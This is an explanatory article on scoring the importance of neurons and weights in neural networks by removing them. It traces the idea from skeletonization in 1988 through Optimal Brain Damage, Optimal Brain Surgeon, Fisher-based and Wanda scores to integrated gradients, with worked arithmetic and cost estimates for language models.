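# Explaining a neural network's decisions by scoring the effect of removing single neurons and weights

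## How removing a neuron gives it an importance score

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from examples. Such networks recognise objects in photographs, translate text and run chatbots. Nobody writes down the rules they follow, and it is hard to tell from the trained numbers why a network produced one answer rather than another. One way to find out is to remove part of the network and measure how much performance drops, which gives that part's importance score. Researchers devised such scores in the late 1980s, partly to make networks smaller and partly to understand them. They now also use them to identify which parts of an image classifier or language model produce a particular decision.

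### The parts of a network

A neuron, the basic part of a neural network, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through a fixed curve. Each weight is the strength of one connection, usually between two neurons. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. Early networks mostly used an S-shaped curve, which is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. Neurons are arranged in layers, and those between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

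Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, have filters instead. A filter is a small set of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. This produces a map of activations, which might show how strongly a certain kind of edge appears at each position. Removing the filter removes the entire map.

A forward pass runs an input through the network's layers to get an output. The loss is a number that measures how wrong that output is. If the right output is 1 and the network gives 0.9, the absolute error is 0.1 and the squared error is 0.01, and either can serve as the loss. Language models predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct token. This loss is zero if that probability was 1 and about 0.69 if it was one half.

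The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. A backward pass computes all the slopes together, starting from the loss and working back through the layers. Training repeatedly nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

Today's language models are transformers, which hold a vector (a list of numbers) for each token of the text. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which works on one token at a time. Each block adds its output to the vector, so the vector is a running sum of the blocks' outputs so far. This sum is usually called the residual stream, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) define it this way in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

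The neurons of a transformer sit in the middle of the MLP blocks. Each one has two vectors that training has fixed. The first, k, determines when the neuron is active: the block multiplies k with the incoming vector x, number by number, adds up the products and applies a curve f. The second, v, is what the neuron contributes. In the notation of Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, slightly simplified:

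activation hᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

output of the block = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + h₃v₃ + …

This reading of the block comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which treats k as a key and v as the value stored under it. A neuron's direct contribution is therefore always the same vector, scaled by its activation. To remove the neuron, researchers set h to zero, which eliminates its term from the sum. Some set h to its average value instead, which can change the result. Even a small model has many neurons to choose from. One that Mishra (2026) examined in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* has 1.5 billion weights and 250,880 neurons, 8,960 in each layer.

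### Performance with the neuron and without it

The idea of scoring a neuron by its removal comes from a paper of 1988 by two researchers at the University of Colorado, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*. A textbook of the following decade, *Neural Smithing* by Reed and Marks (1999), lists it first among the methods that prune a network by its sensitivity to removals, ahead of Optimal Brain Damage, a similar score for single weights. Mozer and Smolensky called their quantity "relevance". It is what this literature now mostly calls importance:

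importance of neuron i = error without neuron i − error with neuron i

If the network's error is 0.20 with the neuron and 0.50 without it, the neuron's score is 0.30. A score near zero means the network does about as well without the neuron, and a negative score means it does better. The definition has barely changed since. In November 2026, Mishra scored a component by how much removing it raised the loss on a chosen set of tokens.

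A neuron's importance depends on the measure of error, the data, and the rest of the network, which is left unchanged. Mozer and Smolensky measured the error over all the training examples, which gives a score for the task as a whole. To explain a single decision, one can use a single input and replace the error with the output being explained, such as the network's score for "cat".

Mozer and Smolensky gave several reasons why the size of a neuron's outgoing weights can be a poor guide to its importance. Inspecting weights is easier than removing neurons, and a neuron with large outgoing weights should have a large effect on the next layer, but this reasoning can fail.

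Removing a neuron with strong outgoing connections can leave the output almost unchanged. Its effects may cancel, as when it increases the activation of two other neurons equally and one raises the output as much as the other lowers it. The receiving neurons may also be saturated, meaning they are on the flat part of their activation curve. With a standard S-shaped curve, an incoming sum of 10 gives an activation of 0.99995, and removing a neuron that contributed 3 of those 10 only lowers the activation to 0.9991. Or the receiving neurons may have only weak connections onward, so that even a strong effect on them barely reaches the output.

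Last, the neuron may have nearly the same activation whatever the input. If it always adds about 4 to the next neuron's sum, you could delete it and raise that neuron's bias by 4, and almost nothing would change. This case is also awkward for removal, because setting the neuron to zero without correcting the bias does real damage, so a neuron that only supplies a constant would get a high score under a naive method.

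### Weights that mirror the data

Mozer and Smolensky's first experiment shows the gap between weights and importance in a tiny network with four inputs (A to D), one hidden neuron and one output. In the ten training examples, input A always agrees with the correct output, B agrees fairly often, C slightly more often than chance, and D no more than chance. The network therefore needs only A to get every example right. Mozer and Smolensky trained it 100 times from different random starting weights and averaged the results.

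| Input | Correlation with the correct output | Weight to the hidden neuron | Estimated importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 3.15 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.23 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.0 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

The importance scores in the last column, which are quick estimates made from slopes, are close to zero for every input except A. The weights follow the correlations instead, so someone reading only the weights would conclude that the network relies mainly on A and somewhat on B and C. Removing the inputs showed the same pattern as the estimates more clearly, with a score of 5.36 for A and almost nothing for the others.

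The arithmetic shows how B can have a sizeable weight but no importance. Inputs in this experiment are either −1 or 1. With the average weights, and ignoring the bias, A contributes either −3.15 or 3.15, while B, C and D together contribute at most 2.07 in either direction, so they can never overturn A. Training probably gave B its weight because B was a decent guide to the answer early on, and nothing afterwards forced the weight back down.

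Segee and Carter (1991), in *Fault Tolerance of Pruned Multilayer Networks*, doubted that this happens outside toy problems. They trained networks of 150 to 250 weights to compute the sine of a number, pruned some of them by Mozer and Smolensky's method, and then set each remaining weight to zero in turn. The importance estimates tracked the damage, but so did weight size, which needs no extra computation. In one typical pair of networks, pruning the least important neurons had removed the small weights, leaving 62 of 180. Segee and Carter granted that an unimportant neuron could have large weights, but wrote that "this does not seem to occur in practice".

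They used a network with a single input, which has no redundant cues like B and C for the weights to pick up. Those cues are what made the two measures differ. Language models have many redundant cues, and weight size is a poor guide to importance in them. Mishra tested it on attention heads, the units of an attention block, which are much larger than neurons. One model with 336 heads solved 63% of a set of school mathematics problems. Deleting the 40 heads with the smallest weights reduced this to 1.2%. Deleting the 40 with the lowest importance scores, measured on the model's written reasoning, roughly halved it.

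Segee and Carter also noticed that even the most important neurons had some weights whose removal made virtually no difference. A neuron's score therefore doesn't show how important each of its connections is, so weights need their own scores.

### The rule and the exception

Mozer and Smolensky wanted to shrink networks and also to describe their behaviour by a few rules instead of an enormous number of parameters. They complained that if you open up a network "all you can see is a big pile of goo". To describe a network's behaviour, they argued, a simple network that is right in 95% of cases may be preferable to a complex one that is right in all of them. They trained the network, scored its neurons or inputs, deleted the one with the lowest score, retrained, and repeated these steps until only the skeleton remained.

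In one test, the network had to tell eastbound from westbound trains in a set of drawings, given seven features of each train. Six features were partly correlated with the answer, and the trained network made some use of nearly all of them. Two features are enough if they are either a long car and a triangular load or an open car and white wheels. Using importance scores to cut the inputs from seven to two left one of these pairs in all 100 runs. Deleting inputs at random would leave one of them 9.5% of the time, since there are 21 possible pairs.

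In another example, the network has four inputs that are each on or off, giving 16 possible cases. The output should be on when two of the inputs, A and B, are both on (four cases) or when all four inputs are off (one case), and off in the other eleven. After training, one of the network's two hidden neurons detects the rule, "A and B", and the other detects the exception, "all off". The rule neuron alone gives the right answer in 15 of the 16 cases.

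The importance scores reflected this, as they should. Over 100 trained networks, the estimated importance averaged 1.49 for the rule neuron and 0.17 for the exception neuron. Removing the exception neuron leaves a network that follows a single rule and gets one case wrong.

Those figures use the absolute error. Mozer and Smolensky had trained the networks on the squared error, as was usual. When they also used the squared error to estimate importance, the order reversed, with the rule neuron getting 0.029 and the exception neuron 0.033. By these scores, the network mainly detects the case where everything is off, which is absurd.

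Both calculations used the same networks, but the estimate relies on the slope of the error, and the slope of a squared error shrinks as the error does. In an invented example, the 15 ordinary cases are each off by 0.01 at the end of training, and the exception, which the network always learns last, is off by 0.2. The slope of a squared error is twice the remaining error, so each ordinary case counts for 0.02 and the exception for 0.4. Together the 15 ordinary cases count for 0.3, less than the exception alone. With the absolute error, every case has a slope of 1, however small the remaining error, so the ordinary cases together count 15 times as much as the exception. In effect, the squared error weighted each case by its remaining error, so the neuron that had done its job almost perfectly looked dispensable.

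Mishra found a similar problem in current language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning text has usually stated the answer already, so the model only has to copy it. Scoring the final answer, though the obvious choice, may therefore not show which parts of the model matter for solving the problem. Across four models, the loss on the answer tokens was between 0.00009 and 0.0036. Deleting the reasoning from the text raised it by 1.24 to 1.65.

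Scores based on such a small loss were a poor guide. In two of the models, a single attention head received more than 96% of the total importance, and the order of the rest was close to arbitrary. In the two smaller models, pruning by these scores lowered accuracy by 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points compared with pruning by scores taken on the reasoning tokens. The results for the two larger models were too noisy to support a conclusion. Mishra removed the heads one by one, whereas the 1988 work estimated the effect of removal from slopes. So even an exact measurement can mislead if the error it measures hardly depends on the computation one wants to explain.

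### What pruning and explanation require of a ranking

Mozer and Smolensky used one ranking both to prune a network and to explain it, and many researchers still do. *Pruning by Explaining* (Yeom, Seegerer et al., 2019) used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output back through the layers and gives each neuron a share of it, to choose which weights and filters to delete. Those with the smallest shares were removed. LRP was originally a way to show which parts of an image had led to a classification, but it also worked well for pruning, and clearly beat the alternatives when the network was not retrained afterwards. This success does not by itself show that LRP's explanations were right.

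Pruning and explanation use opposite ends of the importance ranking, so a score that works for pruning may not work for explanation. An engineer who wants to delete 300 of a network's 1,000 neurons only needs to know which 300 rank lowest. Shuffling the other 700 in the ranking would produce the same pruned network. A researcher who wants to explain a decision by naming the ten neurons most responsible for it needs to know which of those 700 rank highest, and the order of the bottom 300 doesn't matter.

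The mistakes also have different consequences for the engineer and for an explanation. Giving an unimportant neuron a high score wastes a little of the engineer's memory by keeping a neuron that could have been removed, but in an explanation it is a false statement about how the network works. Giving an important neuron a low score harms both, though the engineer can often repair the damage by retraining, as Mozer and Smolensky did after every cut. Retraining can't fix an explanation of the original network, because it produces a different network.

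Current work on language models relies heavily on the top-scoring neurons. Arora and colleagues explain a behaviour by taking the highest-scoring neurons until they have enough, and Naganna and colleagues keep the top 200 in each layer to explain how a model does arithmetic. For these purposes a score should be faithful, meaning that it should correctly predict which removals do much damage and which do little.

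One scoring method can be better at finding what a model can spare, while another is better at finding what it needs. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compared LRP with integrated gradients, which averages the slope at several points, on the 8-billion-weight model Llama 3.1. The study scored the rows of all the model's weight matrices, a broader class than MLP neurons, and measured damage by perplexity, a prediction error for which lower is better. Deleting the 30% of rows with the lowest scores left a perplexity of 98 under integrated gradients and 830 under LRP, so integrated gradients was much better at finding rows the model could spare. Deleting the 30% with the highest scores left a perplexity of 1.4 million under integrated gradients and 8.3 million under LRP, so LRP was better at finding rows the model needed, though both deletions ruined the model.

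Even a score that is right at both ends does not establish which mechanism produces a behaviour. Eswar and colleagues point out that several largely different sets of rows can each be enough to produce the same behaviour, so finding one of them does not show that it is *the* mechanism. This matters for explanation but not for pruning, which only needs one set that works. In the train problem, for example, either pair of inputs was enough, and an engineer could be happy with whichever pair was left.

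## Estimating the effect of a removal from derivatives

To measure every neuron's importance exactly, you have to remove each neuron in turn and run the network over all the data again. Mozer and Smolensky thought this took too much computation even for the small networks of 1988, so they predicted the effect of a removal from the slope of the error. Many later scores refine that prediction. It can be nearly exact or wrong by a factor of ten or more, depending on how much the slope changes between the network with the neuron and the network without it.

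### A gate on each neuron

Mozer and Smolensky imagined multiplying each neuron's activation by its own gate, a, before it reaches the next layer. Setting a to 1 leaves the network unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes the neuron. The neuron's importance is therefore the loss at a = 0 minus the loss at a = 1.

Between these two values the loss follows some curve. If the curve were a straight line, its slope at a = 1 would be enough to predict the loss at a = 0. Closing the gate changes a by −1, so the loss would change by minus the slope. That slope is the neuron's activation h times g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, because a small change in a changes the neuron's output by h times as much. This gives the first-order estimate:

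importance ≈ −h × g

If a neuron has an activation of 2 and the loss falls by 0.05 per unit of activation, then g is −0.05 and the estimated importance is 0.1. One backward pass gives g for every neuron without closing any gates. Mozer and Smolensky found that the slope fluctuated strongly over time, so they used a running average that added 80% of the old value to 20% of the new one. For a single weight w the estimate is −w × g, where g is now the slope of the loss with respect to that weight.

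Real loss curves bend. The Taylor expansion, the standard way to predict a function from its derivatives at one point, corrects for this with further terms:

importance = −h × g + ½ × h² × c − …

Here c is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The first-order estimate keeps only the first term, and the second-order estimate keeps the first two.

Suppose a network has to pick one of two answers, and its loss is ln(1 + exp(−z)), where z is the logit, or raw score, of the right answer. Two neurons each add 4 to z and nothing else contributes, so z is 8 and the loss is 0.0003. Removing one neuron lowers z to 4 and raises the loss by 0.0178, to 0.0181. The slope at z = 8 is only −0.000335, so the first-order estimate of the increase is 4 × 0.000335, or 0.0013. The curvature is also about 0.000335 and adds ½ × 16 × 0.000335, which brings the second-order estimate to 0.0040. A third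 term would bring it only to 0.0076.

The estimates are so low because the output is saturated. At z = 8 the network already gives the right answer a probability of 99.97%, and the loss is almost flat. The loss gets much steeper as z falls to 4, but the derivatives at z = 8 barely reflect this. The estimates are much more accurate when the output is less saturated. If a neuron raises z from 0 to 1, removing it raises the loss by 0.380, and the two estimates are 0.269 and 0.367.

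Saturation therefore distorts comparisons between effects as well as their estimated sizes. The true effects in these two cases differ by a factor of 21, while the first-order estimates differ by a factor of 200. Averaging the estimates over many inputs will mostly highlight the neurons that matter when the network is unsure. One remedy is to score the effect on z, which is linear here, so the first-order estimate is exactly 4. Another is integrated gradients, which also uses gradients from the steeper part of the curve.

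*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) tested how closely a real model follows a straight line, using a language model with 1.5 billion weights and eight school mathematics problems. The study shrank the residual-stream vector of one token at one layer by various fractions and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. Among the cases where removal had the largest effect, the median drop was within about 10% of the first-order prediction. This suggests that a straight line is often a fair approximation, although the median doesn't show how large the errors were in the worst cases, and a residual-stream vector is much larger than a neuron's contribution.

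### Optimal Brain Damage

The first-order estimate has another weakness when averaged over the training data. Training adjusts each weight until moving it slightly in either direction no longer lowers the average loss. The average slope is then zero for every weight, so −w × g is zero too, even for essential weights. The slope at a neuron's gate is also zero, because closing the gate slightly has the same effect as shrinking all the neuron's outgoing weights slightly, and the slopes for those weights are zero.

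Mozer and Smolensky avoided this problem by training on the squared error but scoring on the absolute error, whose slope isn't necessarily zero where the squared error is lowest. Explaining a single decision also avoids it, because only the average slope over the training data has to be zero. But the first-order term is close to useless for scoring weights on the loss the network was trained on.

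In 1989 Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, turned this into a simplification. If the slope is zero, one can drop it and use the curvature. For the deletion of a whole set of weights, the Taylor expansion is:

change in loss = −Σ wᵢgᵢ + ½ Σ wᵢ²hᵢᵢ + ½ Σ wᵢwⱼhᵢⱼ + …

In this formula hᵢᵢ is the curvature for weight i, and the last sum runs over pairs of different weights. Its cross terms hᵢⱼ express how much a change in weight j alters the slope for weight i. All these numbers together form a square table called the Hessian matrix. For a network of about 2,600 weights it had 6.5 million entries, which Le Cun and colleagues considered too many to compute, so they made three approximations:

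- The "extremal" approximation assumes that training has reached a minimum. The first sum is then zero, and no curvature can be negative.
- The "diagonal" approximation drops the cross terms, so that the effect of deleting several weights is the sum of their separate effects.
- The "quadratic" approximation drops everything beyond the second-order terms.

What remains is a score for each weight, which they called its saliency:

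saliency of weight k = ½ × hₖₖ × wₖ²

A small weight can have a higher saliency than a large one. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 50 has a saliency of 0.25, while a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.1 has a saliency of 0.05. Computing the curvatures takes about as much work as computing the gradient.

Le Cun and colleagues tried the method on a network that read handwritten digits from postal codes. It had about 100,000 connections, but many shared a value, so there were only 2,578 adjustable weights. They deleted weights in order of saliency and compared the actual rise in the error with the sum of the saliencies. The two agreed well up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights, and then the actual error rose faster than predicted. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 weights and keep almost the same performance on the training and test data.

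They gave two reasons for the growing gap. First, cross terms matter more as more weights are deleted, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of weights. Second, once the small weights are gone, larger weights are deleted, and their higher-order terms are no longer negligible.

Adding up the saliencies of individual weights ignores the cross terms between them. Suppose two weights both equal 1, each has a curvature of 1, and the cross term between them is 0.9. Each has a saliency of 0.5, so the predicted effect of deleting both is 1.0. Including the cross term changes the prediction to ½ × (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9), or 1.9. If the cross term were −0.9, the predicted effect would be only 0.1. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), a study of why language models agree too readily with their users, points out that first-order scores have the same problem, and that deleting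 only a few weights does not guarantee that the neglected terms are small.

The 800 accurate predictions are for the weights with the lowest scores, where the quadratic approximation is most accurate. They are weaker evidence that the approximation works for the high-scoring weights that explanations rely on, because deleting those weights changes the network substantially.

The assumption that training has reached a minimum is also doubtful in larger networks. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, found that some curvatures in an image classifier were negative. Optimal Brain Damage gives the parts with negative curvature negative scores, so a pruning procedure deletes them first, as if removing them were sure to help. The classifier deteriorated quickly when they pruned it this way without retraining, although the scores correlated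 well with the measured effects once they ignored the sign. The problem can't be ruled out in language models either. *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that the curvatures it uses cannot be negative in the output layer, but notes that this is not guaranteed for earlier layers.

Le Cun and colleagues also used their saliency scores to study a network, which is closer to explanation than automatic pruning is. They plotted the scores of 10,000 parameters in an earlier digit-reading network and were surprised to see that several large groups were expendable. They removed the second-to-last layer, which halved the number of parameters. The squared error rose tenfold on the training data and by 50% on the test data, yet the network misclassified fewer test digits than before.

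### Optimal Brain Surgeon

In 1992 Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, put the cross terms back. They reported that the cross terms were large in every problem they had looked at, often comparable to the curvatures themselves, and that Optimal Brain Damage therefore often deleted the wrong weight. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deletes a weight and at the same time changes all the others to limit the damage. It starts from the same second-order expansion, again without the slope, and finds the adjustment that gives the smallest rise in loss while setting weight q to zero. The result is:

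score of weight q = w_q² / (2 × [H⁻¹]_qq)

H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian matrix, and [H⁻¹]_qq is its diagonal entry for weight q. A related formula gives the adjustment to every other weight.

The two weights from before both equal 1, with curvatures of 1 and a cross term of 0.9. Optimal Brain Damage gives each a score of 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon gives each a score of 0.095, because when one weight goes to 0, the other can rise from 1 to 1.9 and offset most of the effect. At a true minimum, the Optimal Brain Surgeon score is never higher than the Optimal Brain Damage saliency, because the best adjustment to the other weights is at least as good as leaving them unchanged.

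Removing the weight would make the existing network worse by an estimated 0.5, or by an estimated 0.095 if the other weights were readjusted as well as possible. An engineer who can change the other weights will prefer the second estimate. The first is the relevant one for explanation, because readjusting the weights, like retraining, produces a different network. But a large gap between the two estimates shows that other weights could compensate for the removed one.

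Hassibi and Stork demonstrated the difference on a network of nine weights that computes "exclusive or", meaning that its output is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. In their main example, the smallest weight, the weight with the lowest saliency and the weight with the lowest Optimal Brain Surgeon score were three different weights. After they deleted the weight with the lowest Optimal Brain Surgeon score and made the accompanying adjustment, the network still made no errors. After they deleted either of the other two, retraining could not bring the error back to zero.

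They also hoped to make networks intelligible. On the MONK's problems, a set of benchmark puzzles, they cut three networks from 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4, with no loss of accuracy. They wrote that the logical rules behind the data could be recovered from networks this simple. But the original networks may have reached the same answers differently.

Inverting the full matrix is infeasible for large networks because the computation grows with the cube of the number of weights. *WoodFisher* (Singh and Alistarh, 2020) splits the matrix into blocks and ignores the cross terms between them. Larger blocks gave better results, as expected if the cross terms matter. Recomputing the scores during pruning also helped, since the second-order approximation holds only close to the network it was computed for.

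The same approach works for a whole neuron if we remove its weights together as a block. *S³* (2026) gives block versions of both formulas. The Optimal Brain Damage version adds up the saliencies of the block's weights. The Optimal Brain Surgeon version also includes the cross terms between those weights, and again lets the weights outside the block adjust.

### Squared slopes

Curvatures are hard to compute in modern networks, so most researchers have gone back to slopes. According to *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023), the first-order expansion is the most common way to estimate a change in loss. The average slope vanishes after training, which is why another survey, *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020), says this choice "seems odd". But the slopes on individual examples can still be large, and researchers keep them from cancelling by taking absolute values or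 squares before averaging.

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, multiplied each filter's activations by their gradients, averaged the products over the positions in an image, took the absolute value, and averaged that over the images. If the signed values form a bell curve around zero, the average absolute value is about 0.8 times their standard deviation. The score therefore measures how strongly a filter affects the loss on individual images, whether it raises or lowers it.

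A deeper reason to use squares is that the average squared slope can estimate the curvature. Suppose a network gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 on many similar inputs, and "yes" is right for exactly 80% of them. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit of "yes" is −0.2 where "yes" is right and 0.8 where "no" is right. The average slope is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.8, which is zero. The average squared slope is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. The curvature of the loss is 0.8 × 0.2, which is also 0.16.

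This holds generally when the network's probabilities match the data and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability. The average squared slope is then called the Fisher information. Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018), in *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning*, used it to prune networks that predict where people look in an image. Their estimates were:

importance of a weight ≈ ½ × w² × average of g²

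importance of a neuron or filter ≈ ½ × average of (h × g)²

For a filter, h × g is summed over all image positions and then squared. Theis and colleagues left out the first-order term and found that including it made pruning worse. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) makes the same case for language models. In a fully trained model, the slopes for different tokens cancel across the data, even where changing the weights would greatly alter the loss on individual tokens.

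The Fisher approximation fails for a single confident decision. In the example with z = 8, half the squared first-order estimate is 0.0000009, while the second-order term it is meant to approximate is 0.0027, about 3,000 times larger. The network assigns the wrong answer a probability of about 1 in 3,000. Over a large sample with errors at that rate, the large squared slopes from the rare errors would make up the difference, but a single correct answer includes no such errors. Averaging the squared estimate over the possible answers, weighted by the network's probabilities, fixes this but requires more backward passes.

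Critics similarly object to using the approximation on whole datasets, because squared slopes should shrink towards zero as a network comes to fit its data perfectly. Singh and Alistarh replied that the slopes on individual examples did not vanish in the networks they tested. In small image classifiers, the matrix built from squared slopes had much the same pattern as the Hessian but a different scale. The scores are therefore good enough to rank weights, but they do not reliably predict how much the loss will rise.

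Theis and colleagues also gave a derivation that does not need the network's probabilities to match the data. It measures damage by how far the pruned network's output probabilities diverge from the original's, whatever the right answer is. This divergence is never negative and is zero for the intact network, so the intact network is at a minimum and the slope at every gate is exactly zero. *CoCurve* (2026) proves the same for removals from language models. The plain first-order estimate can't be used with this measure, even for a single input, because it is zero for every removal.

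In their 2019 paper, Molchanov and colleagues defined importance as the squared change in loss when a filter or weight is removed. The first-order estimate for a weight is (g × w)². For a filter, one can either add the products g × w over its weights and square the sum, which is equivalent to using a gate, or square each product and then add the squares. Squaring the sum agreed poorly with the measured effects when the filter had many weights, because the slopes tended to cancel.

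The accuracy of the estimate also depended heavily on the position of the gate. Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation, a step that rescales each filter's outputs to a standard size. In one classifier, Molchanov and colleagues compared the ranking of filters by estimated importance with the ranking by actual removal. For the first filters in each block, the correlation was 0.96 with the gate after the normalisation and 0.28 with the gate before it. This is probably because the normalisation undoes any partial closing of a gate in front of it, so the slope there is close to zero, even though closing the gate completely removes the filter. With the gate after the normalisation, the correlation was at least 0.93 across all layers of three larger classifiers.

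Squares and absolute values discard the sign, so a neuron that lowers the loss can get the same score as one that raises it. This is fine for an engineer who wants to remove neurons without changing the network's behaviour, but an explanation should separate the neurons that favoured an answer from those that counted against it.

Researchers often score language models on text other than their training data. Ma, Fang and Wang (2023), in *LLM-Pruner*, argue that the average slope is then no longer zero, so the first-order term is useful again. They scored groups of connected weights in models of 6 to 13 billion weights using ten short passages of text, and in one version added a Fisher term for the curvature. With so few passages, the slopes would be unlikely to cancel exactly even if the text came from the training data. But when the passages come from elsewhere, the slope partly reflects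 how they differ from the training data, and other passages could give different scores.

### Scores that leave out the loss

The simplest score is the size of the weight, which follows from the second-order formulas under strong assumptions. As Singh and Alistarh point out, the Optimal Brain Surgeon score reduces to the Optimal Brain Damage saliency if all cross terms are zero, and that saliency reduces to ½w² if every weight also has the same curvature. Ranking weights by size is therefore equivalent to using Optimal Brain Damage without any information about the curvature.

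Theis and colleagues give a reason to distrust this score in networks that use the ReLU curve, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If you multiply all of a neuron's incoming weights and its bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network's outputs stay the same, but the score becomes ten times as large for the incoming weights and a tenth as large for the outgoing ones. The scores based on derivatives don't change. When a weight becomes ten times as large, its slope becomes a tenth as large and its curvature a hundredth, so w × g and w² × h stay the same.

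Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, improved on weight size by taking the input into account. Their score, called Wanda, is:

score of a weight = |w| × ‖x‖

Wanda scores a weight by multiplying its absolute value by ‖x‖, the size of the input that reaches it. This size is the square root of the sum of the input's squares over a sample of text. A weight of 0.1 on an input of size 50 scores 5, while a weight of 2 on an input of size 0.5 scores 1. Including input size matters in large language models because a few of their internal values are about 100 times as large as the rest, and small weights attached to those values can have large effects. When Sun and colleagues pruned half the weights of several models, Wanda did much better than pruning by weight size alone. Wanda needs only forward passes and no gradients.

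Wanda is closely related to Optimal Brain Damage. Deleting a weight changes the receiving neuron's sum by w × x for each token, and the squares of these changes add up to exactly w² × ‖x‖², the square of the Wanda score. Sun and colleagues therefore call their method a "renaissance" of Optimal Brain Damage, with the receiving neuron's output in place of the network's loss. The score is exact for that neuron but leaves out everything after it, so a high-scoring weight can still have no effect on the answer because of saturation or weak onward connections.

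Wanda also ranks each weight only against others that feed the same neuron, and removes the same share from each neuron. Sun and colleagues found that this worked better for language models than ranking all the weights in a layer together, though they saw no such benefit in image classifiers. Weights are compared only within a neuron, so the method doesn't show which neurons matter most. The score doesn't depend on which answer the network gave either, so it can't separate the weights behind "cat" from those behind "dog" on the same image.

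Offergeld, Chidiac and colleagues (2024) show in *Subspace Node Pruning* that each score for a neuron combines its squared activation with a sensitivity, and that the scores differ in the sensitivity they use. If the sensitivity is 1, the score measures only how active the neuron is. If it is the squared size of the outgoing weights, the score is a relative of Wanda. The other two sensitivities depend on the loss: the squared gradient, which gives the first-order score, and a term based on the curvature.

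Offergeld and colleagues also replace the neuron's activation in the score with the part of it that a weighted sum of the other neurons in the layer can't reproduce. Those neurons take over the rest, so the score reflects the damage that remains after compensation, as with Optimal Brain Surgeon. Two neurons with identical activations would both score zero, even if deleting either one without adjusting the rest of the network would change the answer.

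## The computational cost of scoring every neuron

The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 neurons in total. Measuring the effect of removing each neuron on 1,000 prompts takes one forward pass per neuron per prompt, or about 459 million passes. A first-order estimate takes 1,000 forward passes and 1,000 backward passes. A backward pass needs roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. If a forward pass took 10 milliseconds, measuring the removals would take 53 days on one processor, and the estimate would take 30 seconds.

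A program can avoid some of this work by storing the results of the layers before the removed neuron, which the removal doesn't affect, and rerunning only the later ones. This saves about half the work on average. Explaining a single decision requires only one prompt, and all 458,752 removals for that prompt would take 76 minutes at the same speed.

Finding out at which token a neuron mattered takes even more passes, because you have to remove the neuron at one token at a time. A prompt of 100 tokens needs 46 million passes. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights.

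### Single weights and the Hessian

Removing each of Llama's 8 billion weights in turn on 1,000 prompts would take 8 trillion forward passes, or about 2,500 years at 10 milliseconds each. First-order scores still need only one backward pass per prompt, so they take little more compute for weights than for neurons.

Memory is the first obstacle to computing second-order scores. The full Hessian of 8 billion weights has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would fill 128 million terabytes at two bytes each. Storing each pair of weights only once would halve that. A Hessian for the neurons' gates is much smaller, with 210 billion entries or 421 gigabytes, but those entries still have to be computed.

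One can avoid storing the matrix by computing only its product with a chosen vector, which takes one extra backward pass. This also gives a way to estimate all the curvatures on the diagonal. Give each neuron a random sign zᵢ, either +1 or −1, multiply the Hessian H by the list of signs, and multiply each result by the neuron's own sign:

zᵢ × (Hz)ᵢ = hᵢᵢ + Σ hᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ

The sum runs over all the other neurons j. Its terms have random signs, so they cancel on average over many draws and leave the curvature hᵢᵢ. They are the only source of noise in each draw, so the estimates are worst where the parts of the network interact most. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) used this method on attention heads.

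### Averaging the slope along a path

Integrated gradients uses extra passes to measure the slope at several points instead of one. Researchers first used it to score the pixels of an image. For a neuron with activation h and replacement value h₀, which is zero for a plain removal, the estimate is:

importance ≈ (h₀ − h) × average slope of the loss between h₀ and h

Using only the slope at h gives the first-order estimate. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, report that the usual recommendation for integrated gradients is 20 to 300 gradient computations. Researchers often use fewer on language models.

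In the earlier example of two neurons that contribute 4 each to a logit of 8, removing one raises the loss by 0.0178, but the first-order estimate is 0.0013. Averaging the slope at ten evenly spaced points gives an estimate of 0.0145, and using more points can bring it arbitrarily close to 0.0178.

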